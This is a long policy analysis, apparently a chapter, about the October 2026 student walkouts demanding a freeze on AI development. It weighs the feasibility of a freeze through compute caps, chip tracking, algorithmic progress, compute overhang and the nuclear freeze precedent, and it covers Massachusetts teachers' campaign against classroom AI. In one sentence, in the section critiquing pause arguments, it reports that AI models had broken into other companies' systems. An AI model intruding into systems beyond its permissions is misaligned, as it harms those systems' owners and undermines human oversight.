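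In return, the coalition accepted a much less precise demand. By October 20 the protesters could have adopted the Sanders–Casar threshold and added a condition on shared benefits. Companies would then have known which training runs to stop, but the partners would have had to agree on how large a share of the benefits was enough.

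## Whether a freeze on AI could work: the arguments

The protesters did not explain how a freeze would work in practice. Most of the detailed arguments about a freeze come from researchers who have tried to design a halt and from politicians who oppose any halt.

### China and other rivals

Opponents in Washington mainly argued that China would continue developing AI. On September 15, House Speaker Mike Johnson said the country could not have a moratorium on AI development without losing its competitive edge to China, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times. Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War* (2026) reported that President Trump warned that tighter safety rules could give China an advantage.

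Some Chinese experts have given reason to doubt that China would join a freeze. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong on December 2 that "development is paramount." But Gao was rejecting appeals from the heads of American companies, one of whom also wanted to cut off China's supply of chips, so his answer is weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to an offer to stop together.

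If the United States stopped alone, it would probably lose its lead within a year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The economist Li Gan uses 12 months, a figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) explains why catching up could take longer than the follower's initial six-month lag. In the model, about 81% of the follower's early progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. Once the leader halts, the follower has less to copy as it closes the gap.

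The best reply is that both countries should stop. Each would then face less danger without falling behind the other, though each would be tempted to cheat. In Gan's model, an agreement holds as long as a country that discovers cheating still has time to restart its own program and respond. That time shrinks from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months after two years, because both countries keep adding chips during the pause, which would let a secret program make the same progress faster. In Gan's main example, the agreement stops being worth keeping after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it prevents any agreement from the start.

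Gan assumed the payoffs behind these figures, so the exact months don't mean much. The direction is more believable, and it is a problem for long pauses. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040. Its plan includes a verified five-year US–Chinese pause, far longer than any agreement lasts in these examples.

The objection also has a political version. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, a rebuttal of the policy writer Anton Leicht, summarizes his view that Congress would pass only a "second best" pause, which would bind only Americans and leave out necessary parts such as export controls. Leicht thinks this would be worse than nothing. The Boston organizers' demand for a national freeze closely fits his description of such a pause.

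The China objection is therefore strong against a long freeze by the United States alone, but much weaker against a freeze of a few months that Congress offers to extend if China joins. The United States would have bargaining power because it and its allies largely control the supply chain for the chips that frontier AI depends on.

### What counts as development

Another objection is that no law can define "AI development." Companies could avoid a narrow definition by renaming what they do, and a broad one would cover hospitals and their X-ray software.

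Proposals for international agreements usually avoid the word "freeze" and limit compute instead. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals, four of which set a ceiling on the operations used to train a model. The ceilings ran from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup>, a thousandfold range that includes the Sanders–Casar threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. MIRI's ceiling, the lowest, would prevent anyone from training another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. MIRI's draft also limits further training of an existing model to 10<sup>23</sup> operations, so that a company could not avoid the ceiling by calling a new model an update.

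AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a different rule, under which companies would have to spend all their compute on inference, meaning running models they have already trained. No chips would be left for research, so nobody would need to define it. The rule would have to count only inference for outside customers, because companies also use inference to improve models, by having them produce huge numbers of practice answers and training them on the best ones.

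The disagreement over numbers shows that any limit is somewhat arbitrary. Nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous, so a limit will stop some harmless models and allow some dangerous ones. Lawmakers accept similar errors when they set speed limits. The objection is a fair criticism of the protesters' wording, but lawmakers can address it in a bill.

### Counting chips and inspecting data centers

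Compute is easier to inspect than most things in software because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips for weeks. The H100, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2023, can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, but perhaps 40% of that in real training. At that rate, a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations takes about 7 million chip-hours. Ten thousand H100s would finish it in a month, while one hundred would need eight years.

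A government enforcing the limit would first have to keep track of new chips. Tracking them is currently the easiest part of enforcement because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces nearly all the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory those processors need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could register each chip at the factory and follow it to a data center.

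They would then have to check what the registered chips were doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how this might work. Inspectors visit a data center, count the chips and install cameras so that nobody can move chips unnoticed. The operator keeps a record of every job, and inspectors rerun a sample to see whether the results match. Finally, they add up the unaccounted-for chip-hours. A site with 10,000 H100s has about 7.3 million chip-hours in a month. If inspectors can verify 95% of them, about 365,000 are left, and the owner would need 19 months to complete one hidden run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

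Inspectors could also limit how fast data moves through the cables between groups of chips. This would hamper training, since chips that train a model together exchange enormous amounts of data, but it would barely affect customers' service, since a chatbot's answers are only text.

Scher and Thiergart warn that most of the methods they reviewed need years of research before anyone can use them. Rerunning jobs, for instance, requires a data center that both governments trust with their secrets. They think inspectors could often substitute for the missing technology if governments were willing to let them inside.

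Finding chips that nobody has declared is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that further work could trace all but roughly a million. Satellites can usually spot a site with 10,000 H100s by its cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 uses the same type of chiller as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-meter shipping container. These estimates assume that the owner isn't hiding the site. If a government concealed one, even 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice.

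Most of these difficulties concern foreign governments. Inside the United States, federal inspectors could enter any data center with a warrant, and the companies' employees have shown they are willing to speak out. The claim that nobody could check compliance is wrong for a domestic freeze at 10<sup>25</sup> operations, though partly right for a treaty with China. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s would need more than nine months for one forbidden run, but several such sites could work together, and a government determined to cheat would probably build something bigger.

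### How better algorithms wear down a fixed limit

All of this assumes that the limit stays meaningful, but researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less compute. Suppose this efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year. A cap of *C* operations then allows, after *t* years, a model as good as one that would have needed

*C* × *g*<sup>*t*</sup>

operations when the cap began. The draft agreement takes *g* to be 3, so a cap of 10<sup>25</sup> is worth 27 times as much after three years, or 2.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The model that a company wanted to train in the earlier example, at 4 × 10<sup>26</sup>, would fit under the cap after about three years and four months. Nobody would have broken the law.

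Other estimates of *g* differ widely, partly because they measure different things. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, gets about 1.6 when training data and model size stay the same. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 for all training, with an 80% chance that the true value is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* covers only the cheapest model to reach each level of capability.

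| Estimate | *g* per year | What a cap of 10<sup>25</sup> allows after three years | When a 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> model fits under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 | 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Nearly 8 years |
| Draft agreement | 3 | 2.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 3 years, 4 months |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 10<sup>28</sup> | 1 year, 7 months |
| MIRI | 60 | 2 × 10<sup>30</sup> | 11 months |

To keep AI at the same level, the government would have to lower the cap as fast as methods improved. With *g* at 3, the cap would be 3.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations after three years, and the hundred chips in the shipping container could do that much in three and a half months. After ten years, a single H100 could exceed the cap in five days. A freeze without an end date therefore can't rely on a compute limit alone, because inspectors would eventually be unable to find the machines that could exceed it.

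However, efficiency might improve more slowly during a freeze. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most past gains came from a few changes that help large models much more than small ones. Over about a decade, efficiency improved more than 3,000-fold near the frontier, but perhaps only about 20-fold for very small training runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* infers that the gains would have looked much smaller if compute had not been growing. A cap on compute might therefore slow the efficiency gains that would weaken it. Epoch AI also suspects that much of the progress comes from better training data, some of which stronger models produce for weaker ones. During a freeze, there would be no new, stronger models to produce such data.

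AI could also push *g* up by doing the research itself. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) simulated AI progress with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of the simulations. The speed of efficiency gains was the largest source of uncertainty about the result.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) concludes that governments would probably need to restrict some AI research to hold back progress for more than a few months. The draft agreement includes such restrictions, although it concedes that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea." Inspectors would interview researchers, and the draft estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that inspectors could check approved training runs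 for new methods, but not runs in secret data centers. Interviews would achieve little once AI systems could do the research.

The October protesters did not ask for limits on research, and many students would probably have hesitated to walk out in support of them. Without such limits, ordinary research progress would probably make the freeze ineffective within a few years.

### Chips that pile up during a freeze

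A freeze could also make AI more dangerous once it was lifted. Companies would keep buying chips during the freeze to serve their customers, and could then use them all for one enormous training run. People in AI safety call this a compute overhang.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives growth rates that allow a rough estimate of the jump that could follow a freeze. A dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute each year, and spending on hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year, so the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. If that continued through a three-year freeze, companies could then train a model with 64 times as much compute as before. If spending stayed flat, they could use about 3.4 times as much. Multiplying these figures by the 27-fold gain from better algorithms gives a jump equivalent to between 90 and 1,700 times the compute.

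The strongest part of the objection is that without a freeze, AI might have come just as far in those three years, but it would have got there through a series of models, and researchers could have noticed problems in one before training the next.

A government can deal with this by raising the limit gradually. If it allowed four times as much compute every six months, companies would need a year and a half to reach the 64-fold increase, and inspectors could test the models at each step. But the regulator would have to stay in charge after the freeze. Under the MIT notice's wording, the halt ends when "a plan is established," so companies could make the whole increase at once unless the plan included these steps.

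*AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay written when GPT-4 was the best model, makes two further criticisms. The first, that a pause would drive research underground or to countries with looser rules, is largely the China objection again. The second is that safety research would suffer if researchers could study only existing models. This was more persuasive in 2023 than in 2026, when models had broken into other companies' systems and researchers had plenty of bad behavior to study.

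### Medicine and science

The harm from delaying AI is clearest in medicine. If better AI would lead to a cure for a disease that kills 100,000 people a year, a two-year freeze could result in 200,000 deaths. Those deaths would matter as much as deaths from an AI disaster, and they are arguably more certain.

Supporters of a freeze can reply that much of this research would continue. Scientists could still use existing models, which have already helped to solve hundreds of mathematics problems. The draft agreement explicitly permits AI for specific applications, and many scientific systems need little compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won its makers a Nobel Prize, took far less than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train. These exceptions would reduce the loss to research but not eliminate it, because a general model that reasons better would probably help with almost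 every disease.

The rest of the disagreement is about how much danger a freeze would prevent. About 60 million people die each year. If the next models let doctors prevent a tenth of those deaths, which is very optimistic, each year of delay would mean 6 million more deaths. A freeze that lowered the chance of human extinction by one percentage point would save about 80 million people on average, counting only those alive today. On these numbers, it would save more lives than it lost if it lasted less than about 13 years. If it lowered the chance by only a tenth of a point, that limit would fall to about 16 months. People who agree about the medical benefits can therefore still disagree about whether a freeze is justified.

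The calculation counts against the shared-benefits condition in the October demand. If safety were settled before that condition was met, further delay would keep harming patients without making them any safer.

### The nuclear freeze movement

Supporters of the AI freeze could point to the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s, which made a simple demand popular very quickly. Lovely recommends it as a model for opponents of the AI companies. In her 1980 call for a nuclear freeze, Randall Forsberg argued that the public avoided campaigns against single weapons because such campaigns involved technical arguments and asked one side to disarm alone. She expected a freeze by both superpowers to attract "overwhelming popular support."

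She was largely right. In November 1980 the activist Randy Kehler and others put the nuclear freeze on the ballot in three state Senate districts in western Massachusetts. It won 59% of the vote in districts that Ronald Reagan carried. Later measures passed almost everywhere they appeared, in votes covering about a third of the American electorate. The usual estimate for the Central Park rally of June 1982 is 1 million people, though a photo caption in *Time for a Transnational Uprising Against a Reckless Escalation* (Solomon, 2023) gives 750,000.

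Congress was less enthusiastic about a nuclear freeze. In August 1982 the House voted 204 to 202 to replace a freeze resolution with a milder one that Reagan preferred. The House passed a freeze resolution in May 1983 by 278 to 149, but the Senate rejected the freeze that October, 58 to 40. These resolutions asked the president to negotiate and would not have stopped any missiles themselves. In 1984 Reagan won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze.

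The two governments never adopted Forsberg's freeze, but they signed a treaty in 1987 that eliminated a class of missiles and another in 1991 that cut their long-range weapons. An opinion piece in the Daily Hampshire Gazette credits the movement with these treaties, and the historian Lawrence Wittner argues that public pressure helped turn Reagan toward arms control. Warrior Maven's *China's nuclear weapons explosion* calls this an invented history. From the left, an article in CounterPunch criticizes the campaign for raising awareness but making "no demands on power." Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985 surely mattered a great deal, and so did Reagan's dislike of nuclear weapons. The movement probably made negotiation politically safer and more attractive, without being the main reason it succeeded.

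The comparison works best for the campaign itself. "Freeze AI" is as easy to understand as "freeze the arms race," and Irreplaceable also brought together groups that had little in common. But the nuclear campaign was much broader. Lovely mentions retired admirals, labor unions and advocates of a balanced budget among its supporters, and the historian Henry Maar thinks religious groups were its most important backers. None of Irreplaceable's 22 partners in October was a religious organization.

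The comparison with nuclear weapons works less well for the policy. Two governments owned nearly all the nuclear weapons, and satellites could count missile silos. Companies develop most AI, and they have customers and investors to satisfy. ChinaTechNews' *The Complex Landscape of AI Development* (2026) cites experts who think this makes a slowdown harder to negotiate. The number of companies is probably the smaller problem, since Washington and Beijing could each order their own to stop. The economic motive is more serious because people expect AI to cure diseases and raise productivity, which nobody expected of new warheads.

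Software is also much harder to count than missiles. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that the largest open models, at about a terabyte, fit on a portable drive. Chips in large data centers are the closest equivalent to missile silos, so a freeze has to stop dangerous models before anyone trains them.

Even governments that could count each other's weapons struggled to maintain a pause. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* lists the 1958 halt to nuclear testing among pauses that had no clear end. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, two years before a treaty banned tests above ground. By contrast, the biologists who paused some genetic engineering experiments in 1974 knew fairly well what they were waiting for, and they started again within about two years, once they had agreed on safety rules.

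The nuclear movement also had more time. Seven years passed between Forsberg's call and the first treaty that reduced the arsenals, and existing weapons did not become much more powerful during those years. If efficiency keeps tripling every year, a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would, after seven years, allow models that would have needed about 2,200 times as many operations when the limit was set.

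## October 20: the rallies in San Francisco, Boston and other cities

Nobody seems to have published a figure for how many people took part on October 20. Organizers reported more than 45 walkouts in 31 states, and KQED put the number of cities and campuses at 50. KQED's number probably also came from the organizers, since its reporter covered the San Francisco rally and is unlikely to have checked 50 places in a day.

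On October 14, six days before the protests, Irreplaceable named no sites on its walkout page and wrote that it was still confirming them. By October 16 it had listed 22, in 12 states and the District of Columbia. All 22 were marked "Details coming soon," and their sign-up buttons all led to the same event on Mobilize, a website that campaigns use to recruit volunteers. None were in California, New York or Florida, although protests took place in all three. Another link let anyone host a new walkout, which is probably how the number of sites doubled over the next four days.

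The totals of more than 45 sites and 31 states are barely consistent. If all 22 sites went ahead, the organizers' count of ten campuses in Boston, five more than the page had listed in the area, brings the number of sites to 27. Reaching 31 states would take at least 18 more, one for each new state, even if the District of Columbia counts as a state. New York and California each had at least two sites, which raises the minimum to 47. "More than 45" must therefore mean close to 50, with a single site in nearly every state that joined late.

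Counting campuses also overstates the number of separate protests. The Boston students planned to meet at the State House, so ten walkouts may have produced one rally. That would leave about 40 gatherings nationwide. If each drew 25 to 75 people, roughly what reporters' phrases "about two dozen" and "dozens" suggest, between 1,000 and 3,000 people took part. The real number could easily be lower, because rallies without press coverage were probably smaller. Even 1,000 people would be twice the organizers' upper figure for the London march in February, though they would have been spread across about 40 places.

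Journalists also reported walkouts at two colleges in New York and at Florida A&M University in Tallahassee. The Florida students were worried about surveillance, privacy and jobs, according to *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout calling for a pause* (White, 2026).

| Place | Reported attendance | Evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, outside OpenAI | About two dozen | Report from the rally | KQED |
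| Boston, State House steps | Dozens | Report from the rally | Athol Daily News |
| Purchase, New York (SUNY Purchase) | Dozens | Report on the walkout | News 12 Westchester |
| New York City (Fordham University) | No figure | Report on the walkout | News 12 Westchester |
| Tallahassee, Florida (Florida A&M) | No figure | Report on the walkout | White |
| Los Angeles | No figure | Mention in the San Francisco report | KQED |
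| New Orleans; Leesburg, Georgia; Portland, Maine | No figure | Listing on October 16 | Irreplaceable |

The three sites in the last row were the only ones on the October 16 list that were not colleges. Irreplaceable called them "community walkouts," and no news report confirms that any of them happened. Leesburg is a small town in southwest Georgia, where even a dozen people would have been a good turnout.

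### Outside OpenAI in San Francisco

Jeremy Ornstein of Irreplaceable led the San Francisco rally, and both he and Max Blair of Stop the AI Race spoke to the crowd. KQED quotes two slogans. One, on a sign, was "We Didn't Elect Big Tech," a complaint also made in the 2023 open letter, which objected to "unelected tech leaders." The other was about data centers' use of water. Neither was about extinction, the danger that had led Blair's group to join the coalition.

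The protesters wanted AI development to stop so that the public and Congress could set guardrails for building and using it. This demand was more modest than the one in the MIT workshop notice, which also required a plan for sharing AI's benefits, but it was broader in one way, because rules on use would apply to the chatbots people already have. KQED describes two goals for Irreplaceable, to "give voice to anxiety and anger about AI" and to bring about federal legislation. Two dozen protesters can help voice that anxiety and anger, but they can't do much on their own to bring about legislation.

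KQED places OpenAI's office in the Bayview district, which is almost certainly a mistake. San Francisco Download (2026), in an announcement of Stop the AI Race's march in March, gives the headquarters' address as 1455 Third Street, in Mission Bay, a redeveloped district of offices and laboratories. Third Street runs through both neighborhoods, which may explain the confusion, but the Bayview is a couple of miles farther south. KQED's description could lead readers to mistake the rally for a neighborhood protest, because the Bayview has a long history of fights over industrial pollution.

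The turnout was disappointing for a coalition of 22 partners. In March, QuitGPT brought about three dozen people to the same headquarters at short notice, also on a Tuesday. In September, Stop the AI Race drew about two dozen to its Thursday rally without the help of the unions, climate groups and youth organizations that Irreplaceable later brought together. If those partners asked their Bay Area members to come, few of them did.

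The turnout also has more charitable explanations. San Francisco was not on the list on October 16, so local organizers may have had only a few days to publicize the time and place. Irreplaceable had also put most of its effort into campuses. Because it wanted to show support in 31 states, it had less reason to draw a large crowd in one city than a group whose whole plan is to march past three companies' offices.

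### The Massachusetts State House

Irreplaceable sponsored the walkouts nationally, but the Boston rally had a local sponsor, the Massachusetts AI Action Network. The network invited students, professors, workers and other residents to the State House from 1 to 3 p.m. Before the rally, Boston 25 News reported that students were planning a "mass walkout" and named seven universities and colleges they were expected to come from, including MIT and Harvard.

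Dozens of people came to the State House, according to a report that the Athol Daily News carried from the State House News Service, an independent wire service covering Massachusetts government. If "dozens" means fewer than a hundred, an average of fewer than ten people came from each of the ten campuses that organizers counted in Boston, even before subtracting the workers and other residents in the crowd. Some students may have walked out without going to the State House.

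The choice of place was slightly odd, because the protesters wanted a national freeze, which the Massachusetts legislature has no power to impose. The legislature could pass a state law on AI, as California had, and perhaps put pressure on Congress. The best-known speaker talked about public schools, over which the state does have a great deal of power.

Matt Bach, president of the Massachusetts Teachers Association, stood on the steps with students around him and urged education workers to use the "figurative hammer of our solidarity and our imagination" to protect academic freedom and good teaching. He demanded "educators, not ed tech. Schools, not screens. Authentic, not artificial." Ed tech, or educational technology, is the software and devices that companies sell to schools.

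Bach also said that teachers "need to go beyond guidelines and guardrails." The San Francisco protesters wanted guardrails, but the two positions don't strictly conflict, because Bach was talking about classrooms and the protesters about federal rules for AI. Still, a lawmaker would have found it hard to tell from the day's speeches and signs whether good rules would satisfy the movement.

Bach's union has 117,000 members, so even one in a thousand would have outnumbered the crowd of dozens. But the rally took place during school hours, and Massachusetts law forbids public employees to strike. Teachers who walked out together could have been breaking the law, a risk that college students didn't face. The union's support on October 20 was therefore limited to providing a speaker and lending its name, and the turnout is weak evidence of how many teachers agreed with Bach.

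### The teachers' campaign to keep AI out of classrooms

The Massachusetts Teachers Association had its own campaign, with a different demand. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and EdTech Campaign Toolkit* calls for a moratorium on all student-facing generative AI products in schools, from preschool through twelfth grade. "Student-facing" products are those that students use themselves, so a teacher could still ask a chatbot to draft a quiz. New York City's ban on student use, announced in September, stops at eighth grade.

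The union wants public schools and colleges to go without AI until people "fully understand its risks and dangers." Taken literally, that condition might never be met, because people don't fully understand the risks of older media such as television and textbooks either. The demand for a freeze is equally vague about when the freeze would end.

Most of the union's reasons concern children. It fears that students who rely on AI will get less practice in thinking, writing and solving problems, and that technology companies will collect data about them and their families. Other reasons concern teachers, including their job security and control over how they teach. The union's interest in protecting its members' jobs doesn't make its worries about students wrong, and a parent with no stake in teachers' contracts could share them.

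The campaign sharply criticizes "AI literacy," the idea that schools should teach students how AI works and how to use it well. The toolkit calls it a "Trojan Horse," and Bach told the crowd that the phrase was code for "more ed tech subservience." Companies have a commercial reason to get students used to their products, but students will encounter these tools outside school whatever the school decides. A complete moratorium would probably also prevent a class from using a chatbot even to study its mistakes.

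Teachers already had a concrete case in Springfield, in the west of the state, where Alpha School, a private school network built around AI tutoring software, had tried to start a pilot program at a public middle school. The city's educators organized against it. In *Educators, Parents Oppose an AI Intrusion into Public Schools*, an article for the union's members, McLennan (2026) describes this as part of a pattern in which companies introduce AI products that students and teachers have to opt out of. In *SEZP, union debate AI in Springfield classrooms*, Heinonen (2026) writes that by October 6 the argument between the union and the Springfield Empowerment Zone Partnership, which runs a group of the city's schools, had become "an outright controversy."

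Opting out puts the work on parents, who have to learn that a product exists, find out what it does and then ask for an exception for their child. A moratorium reverses the default, so the company has to persuade the district first. This is probably the strongest practical argument for the union's position, although an opt-in rule would have much of the same effect with less disruption.

#### How a local union would get a moratorium

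The toolkit gives local unions two routes. One is through the school committee, as elected school boards are called in Massachusetts, and the union supplies three sample resolutions for it. The first imposes the moratorium, the second combines the moratorium with a policy for approving and using AI, and the third contains only the policy. A committee that chose the third could keep allowing AI in class, so the union evidently expects to settle for less than a moratorium in some towns.

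The other route, collective bargaining, has more legal force. Under Chapter 150E, the state law on public employees' unions, a local union can ask the district for information it needs to represent its members. In the sample letter, the union requests the district's AI policies, a list of the AI programs it uses or has decided to adopt, the data each one collects, and the job titles of employees who do related work. Once it has the answers, the union can demand negotiations and propose contract language. The toolkit has separate versions for schoolteachers, classroom aides, college faculty and college staff.

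Labor law separates mandatory subjects of bargaining, such as pay and hours, from decisions that management may make alone. In a planning sheet included in the toolkit, the Somerville Educators' Union asserts that AI is a mandatory subject. If so, a district would generally have to bargain before bringing in software that changes teachers' working conditions. If AI is instead a question of educational policy, the school committee can make the decision itself and negotiate only about the effects on staff. The Somerville teachers add that their last contract already covered some subjects that the district did not have to discuss, including students' learning conditions.

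Somerville's own demand is stricter than the statewide one. Somerville wants an immediate pause on all use of generative AI and AI agents, by teachers as well as students, until the contract and student policies cover them. The dangers it lists include lost jobs, leaks of private information, discrimination by algorithms, and mass surveillance in cooperation with state and federal authorities. It also plans to ask the district about AI's environmental impact. Together, these concerns cover nearly all of Irreplaceable's case except extinction.

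The teachers' demand would not slow OpenAI's next model, and a federal freeze would not affect Springfield's pilot program, so someone could reasonably support one and oppose the other. The teachers' demand is more likely to succeed in the short run because it needs a majority on a local committee, while the freeze needs an act of Congress.

### Los Angeles, New York, Florida and San Diego

KQED reported that Irreplaceable had organized rallies in Los Angeles, New York and Florida. There is no local report from Los Angeles showing where people met or how many came. The reports from New York and Florida are about college students. News 12 Westchester covered SUNY Purchase and Fordham under a headline about students "across New York." A separate street rally in New York City remains unconfirmed.

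Boston 25 News illustrated its preview of the Boston rally with an Associated Press photograph of an earlier event in New York, which is easy to confuse with the walkout. The photograph shows a small group with signs in front of City Hall on October 5, before a City Council hearing on AI safety. The group wanted restrictions on AI but was not taking part in Irreplaceable's protest.

Students at San Diego State University also protested on October 20, at the student union. They wanted the California State University system to cancel its contract with OpenAI, which is worth $39 million over three years, according to *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI* (Hyson, 2026). Their signs expressed a wide range of worries about AI. The date suggests a connection with the national walkout, and the students may well have supported the walkout too, but it is not clear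 that Irreplaceable counted this protest among its sites.

Their demand was closer to the Massachusetts teachers' than to the freeze, because it concerned the use of a product in education and went to an institution that could grant it. Losing $13 million a year would barely affect OpenAI. But if a public university system canceled such a contract under pressure from its students, students elsewhere would have an example to follow. No one at the San Francisco rally could expect to win a result like that.

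### Press coverage

The walkouts received mostly local coverage and, it seems, little national coverage. Only four newsrooms described protests that had actually happened: KQED in San Francisco, the State House News Service in Boston, News 12 in New York and the television station WTXL in Tallahassee. KPBS, San Diego's public broadcaster, would be a fifth if the protest Hyson covered for it belonged to the same campaign.

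The coverage was narrower than the number of articles suggests. The Athol Daily News ran a Boston report on October 25 that the Daily Hampshire Gazette had already published on October 21. Three other Boston stories were previews, including one from Boston 25 News on October 18 and one from the public broadcaster GBH on October 19. In the GBH story, Adame said that professors as well as students were planning to walk out.

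The third, WHYN's *Boston-Area College Students To Participate In Nationwide Demonstration On A-I Development* (2026), was a short radio notice on the morning of the protest. Several iHeart-owned stations carried it. It lists the same seven universities and colleges as Boston 25 News, in the same order, and almost the same speech topics, so both probably drew on one announcement by the organizers. The picture beside the notice shows actors on a picket line in New York.

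Previews are good evidence of what organizers hoped for, but not of who came. Boston's rally drew dozens of people, far short of the "mass walkout" in the previews. All that is known about the size of the crowds in San Francisco and Boston comes from one news organization for each city.

The protests struggled to attract wider attention, partly because political reporters were busy covering the election two weeks away. The protests were also small and scattered, so national broadcasters had no single crowd to film. In September, by contrast, Jacob Coxon had reached more than 100 million people overnight with a few posts about leaving Anthropic. He had inside knowledge and had given up a job, which made his story more newsworthy to editors than two dozen people on a sidewalk.

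Local coverage still had some value for Irreplaceable. The group's plan for 2026 was to recruit people already angry about AI, and viewers in Tallahassee or Westchester County could see students from a nearby college asking for a freeze. For a viewer who wanted to join, that might have been more useful than a national story about San Francisco.

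## October 20: the student walkouts

Reporters described walkouts at SUNY Purchase, Fordham University and Florida A&M on October 20. None was among the 19 colleges Irreplaceable had listed by October 16. Students there may have signed up in the last four days, or planned their own protests earlier and told the national organizers late.

Purchase is the only one of the three with even a rough headcount. News 12 Westchester reported that dozens of students from different majors took part. The college has about 3,000 students, so a crowd of 50 would have been one in 60. The rally at the Massachusetts State House also drew dozens of people, but its organizers were recruiting from universities with well over 100,000 students in total.

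Purchase may have done better partly because it is best known for its conservatories and art school. Irreplaceable accuses AI companies of stealing people's work, which probably matters more to young illustrators and composers than to most students. This is a guess, since none of the students News 12 quotes talks about art.

At Fordham the station spoke to a freshman, Quincy Aust, but did not say how many people protested. It credited Irreplaceable with organizing the protest nationally and did not name a student leader at either college. It also did not report how many protesters left a class. A student who joins a rally between classes gives up much less than one who misses a lecture, so "walkout" may overstate what some of the protesters gave up.

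### The campuses on Irreplaceable's list

| Campus | Evidence | Number of students |
|---|---|---|
| SUNY Purchase | News 12 Westchester reported a walkout | Dozens |
| Fordham | News 12 Westchester reported a walkout | No figure |
| Florida A&M | White reported a walkout | No figure |
| MIT, Boston University, Northeastern, Wellesley, UMass Boston | On Irreplaceable's list; organizers expected students at the State House | No figure for any campus |
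| Harvard, Tufts | Not on the October 16 list; organizers expected students at the State House | No figure for either campus |
| Brown, Rhode Island, Rutgers, Pittsburgh, Johns Hopkins, Maryland (College Park), Maryland (Baltimore County), Salisbury, George Washington, Michigan, Wayne State, Wisconsin, Arkansas, Central Oklahoma | On Irreplaceable's list | Unconfirmed |

It is unclear whether anyone walked out at the 14 colleges in the last row. As of October 16, Irreplaceable had not published a time or meeting place for any of them. Organizers could still have arranged walkouts by Tuesday, or dropped their plans without telling anybody.

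The colleges on the list were also geographically concentrated, with nine of the 19 in Massachusetts or Maryland. Maryland's four included Salisbury University, a fairly small public college on the Eastern Shore that a campaign seeking the most prominent campuses would be unlikely to pick. More likely, a few active organizers in each state recruited people they knew at nearby schools.

Two days after the 19-college version of the list, Boston 25 News reported that organizers also expected students from Harvard and Tufts. If the organizers' later count of ten Boston campuses is right, at least three more joined in the last two days.

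### How organizers recruited students

Between October 14 and 16, Irreplaceable changed the main buttons on its walkout page from joining the walkout and signing the demand to hosting a new walkout and finding one nearby. With four days left, the group probably needed people to lead walkouts on their campuses more than it needed more sign-ups.

The page set no conditions for hosting. A student could create a walkout through the event form on Mobilize, the volunteer recruitment website, without belonging to a partner group or having persuaded anyone else to come. Irreplaceable could therefore quickly reach colleges where it had no contacts. But one person could also add a site to the national total, which is another reason to treat the organizers' count of more than 45 as a count of planned walkouts.

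Irreplaceable appealed to students with the history of the nuclear freeze, writing above the sign-up link, "They walked out in 1982. Now it's our turn." But the Central Park rally was on a Saturday, June 12, 1982, so the marchers had no classes to leave. Many had traveled from other states, which would have been much harder on a Tuesday like October 20.

Several partners had experience reaching young people. Gen-Z for Change grew out of a network of social media creators who supported Joe Biden in 2020. Voters of Tomorrow has student chapters, and Blue Future recruits young people to work on Democratic campaigns. These groups could spread the word quickly, but all of them work on elections, and the midterms were two weeks away. A chapter leader who spent October 20 on a walkout had one less day to register voters or knock on doors. Campus Climate Network, whose members are student groups,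 had less of a conflict, but it joined the list of partners late.

The Women's March had organized a far bigger student walkout on March 14, 2018, a month after a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida. Its youth branch called the protest, and hundreds of thousands of students left their classrooms for 17 minutes. The students were responding to a recent massacre, they had about four weeks to prepare, and many schools let them leave. Irreplaceable may also have had four weeks, but it lacked the other two advantages, and local organizers in most places seem to have had much less time.

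#### The MIT workshop

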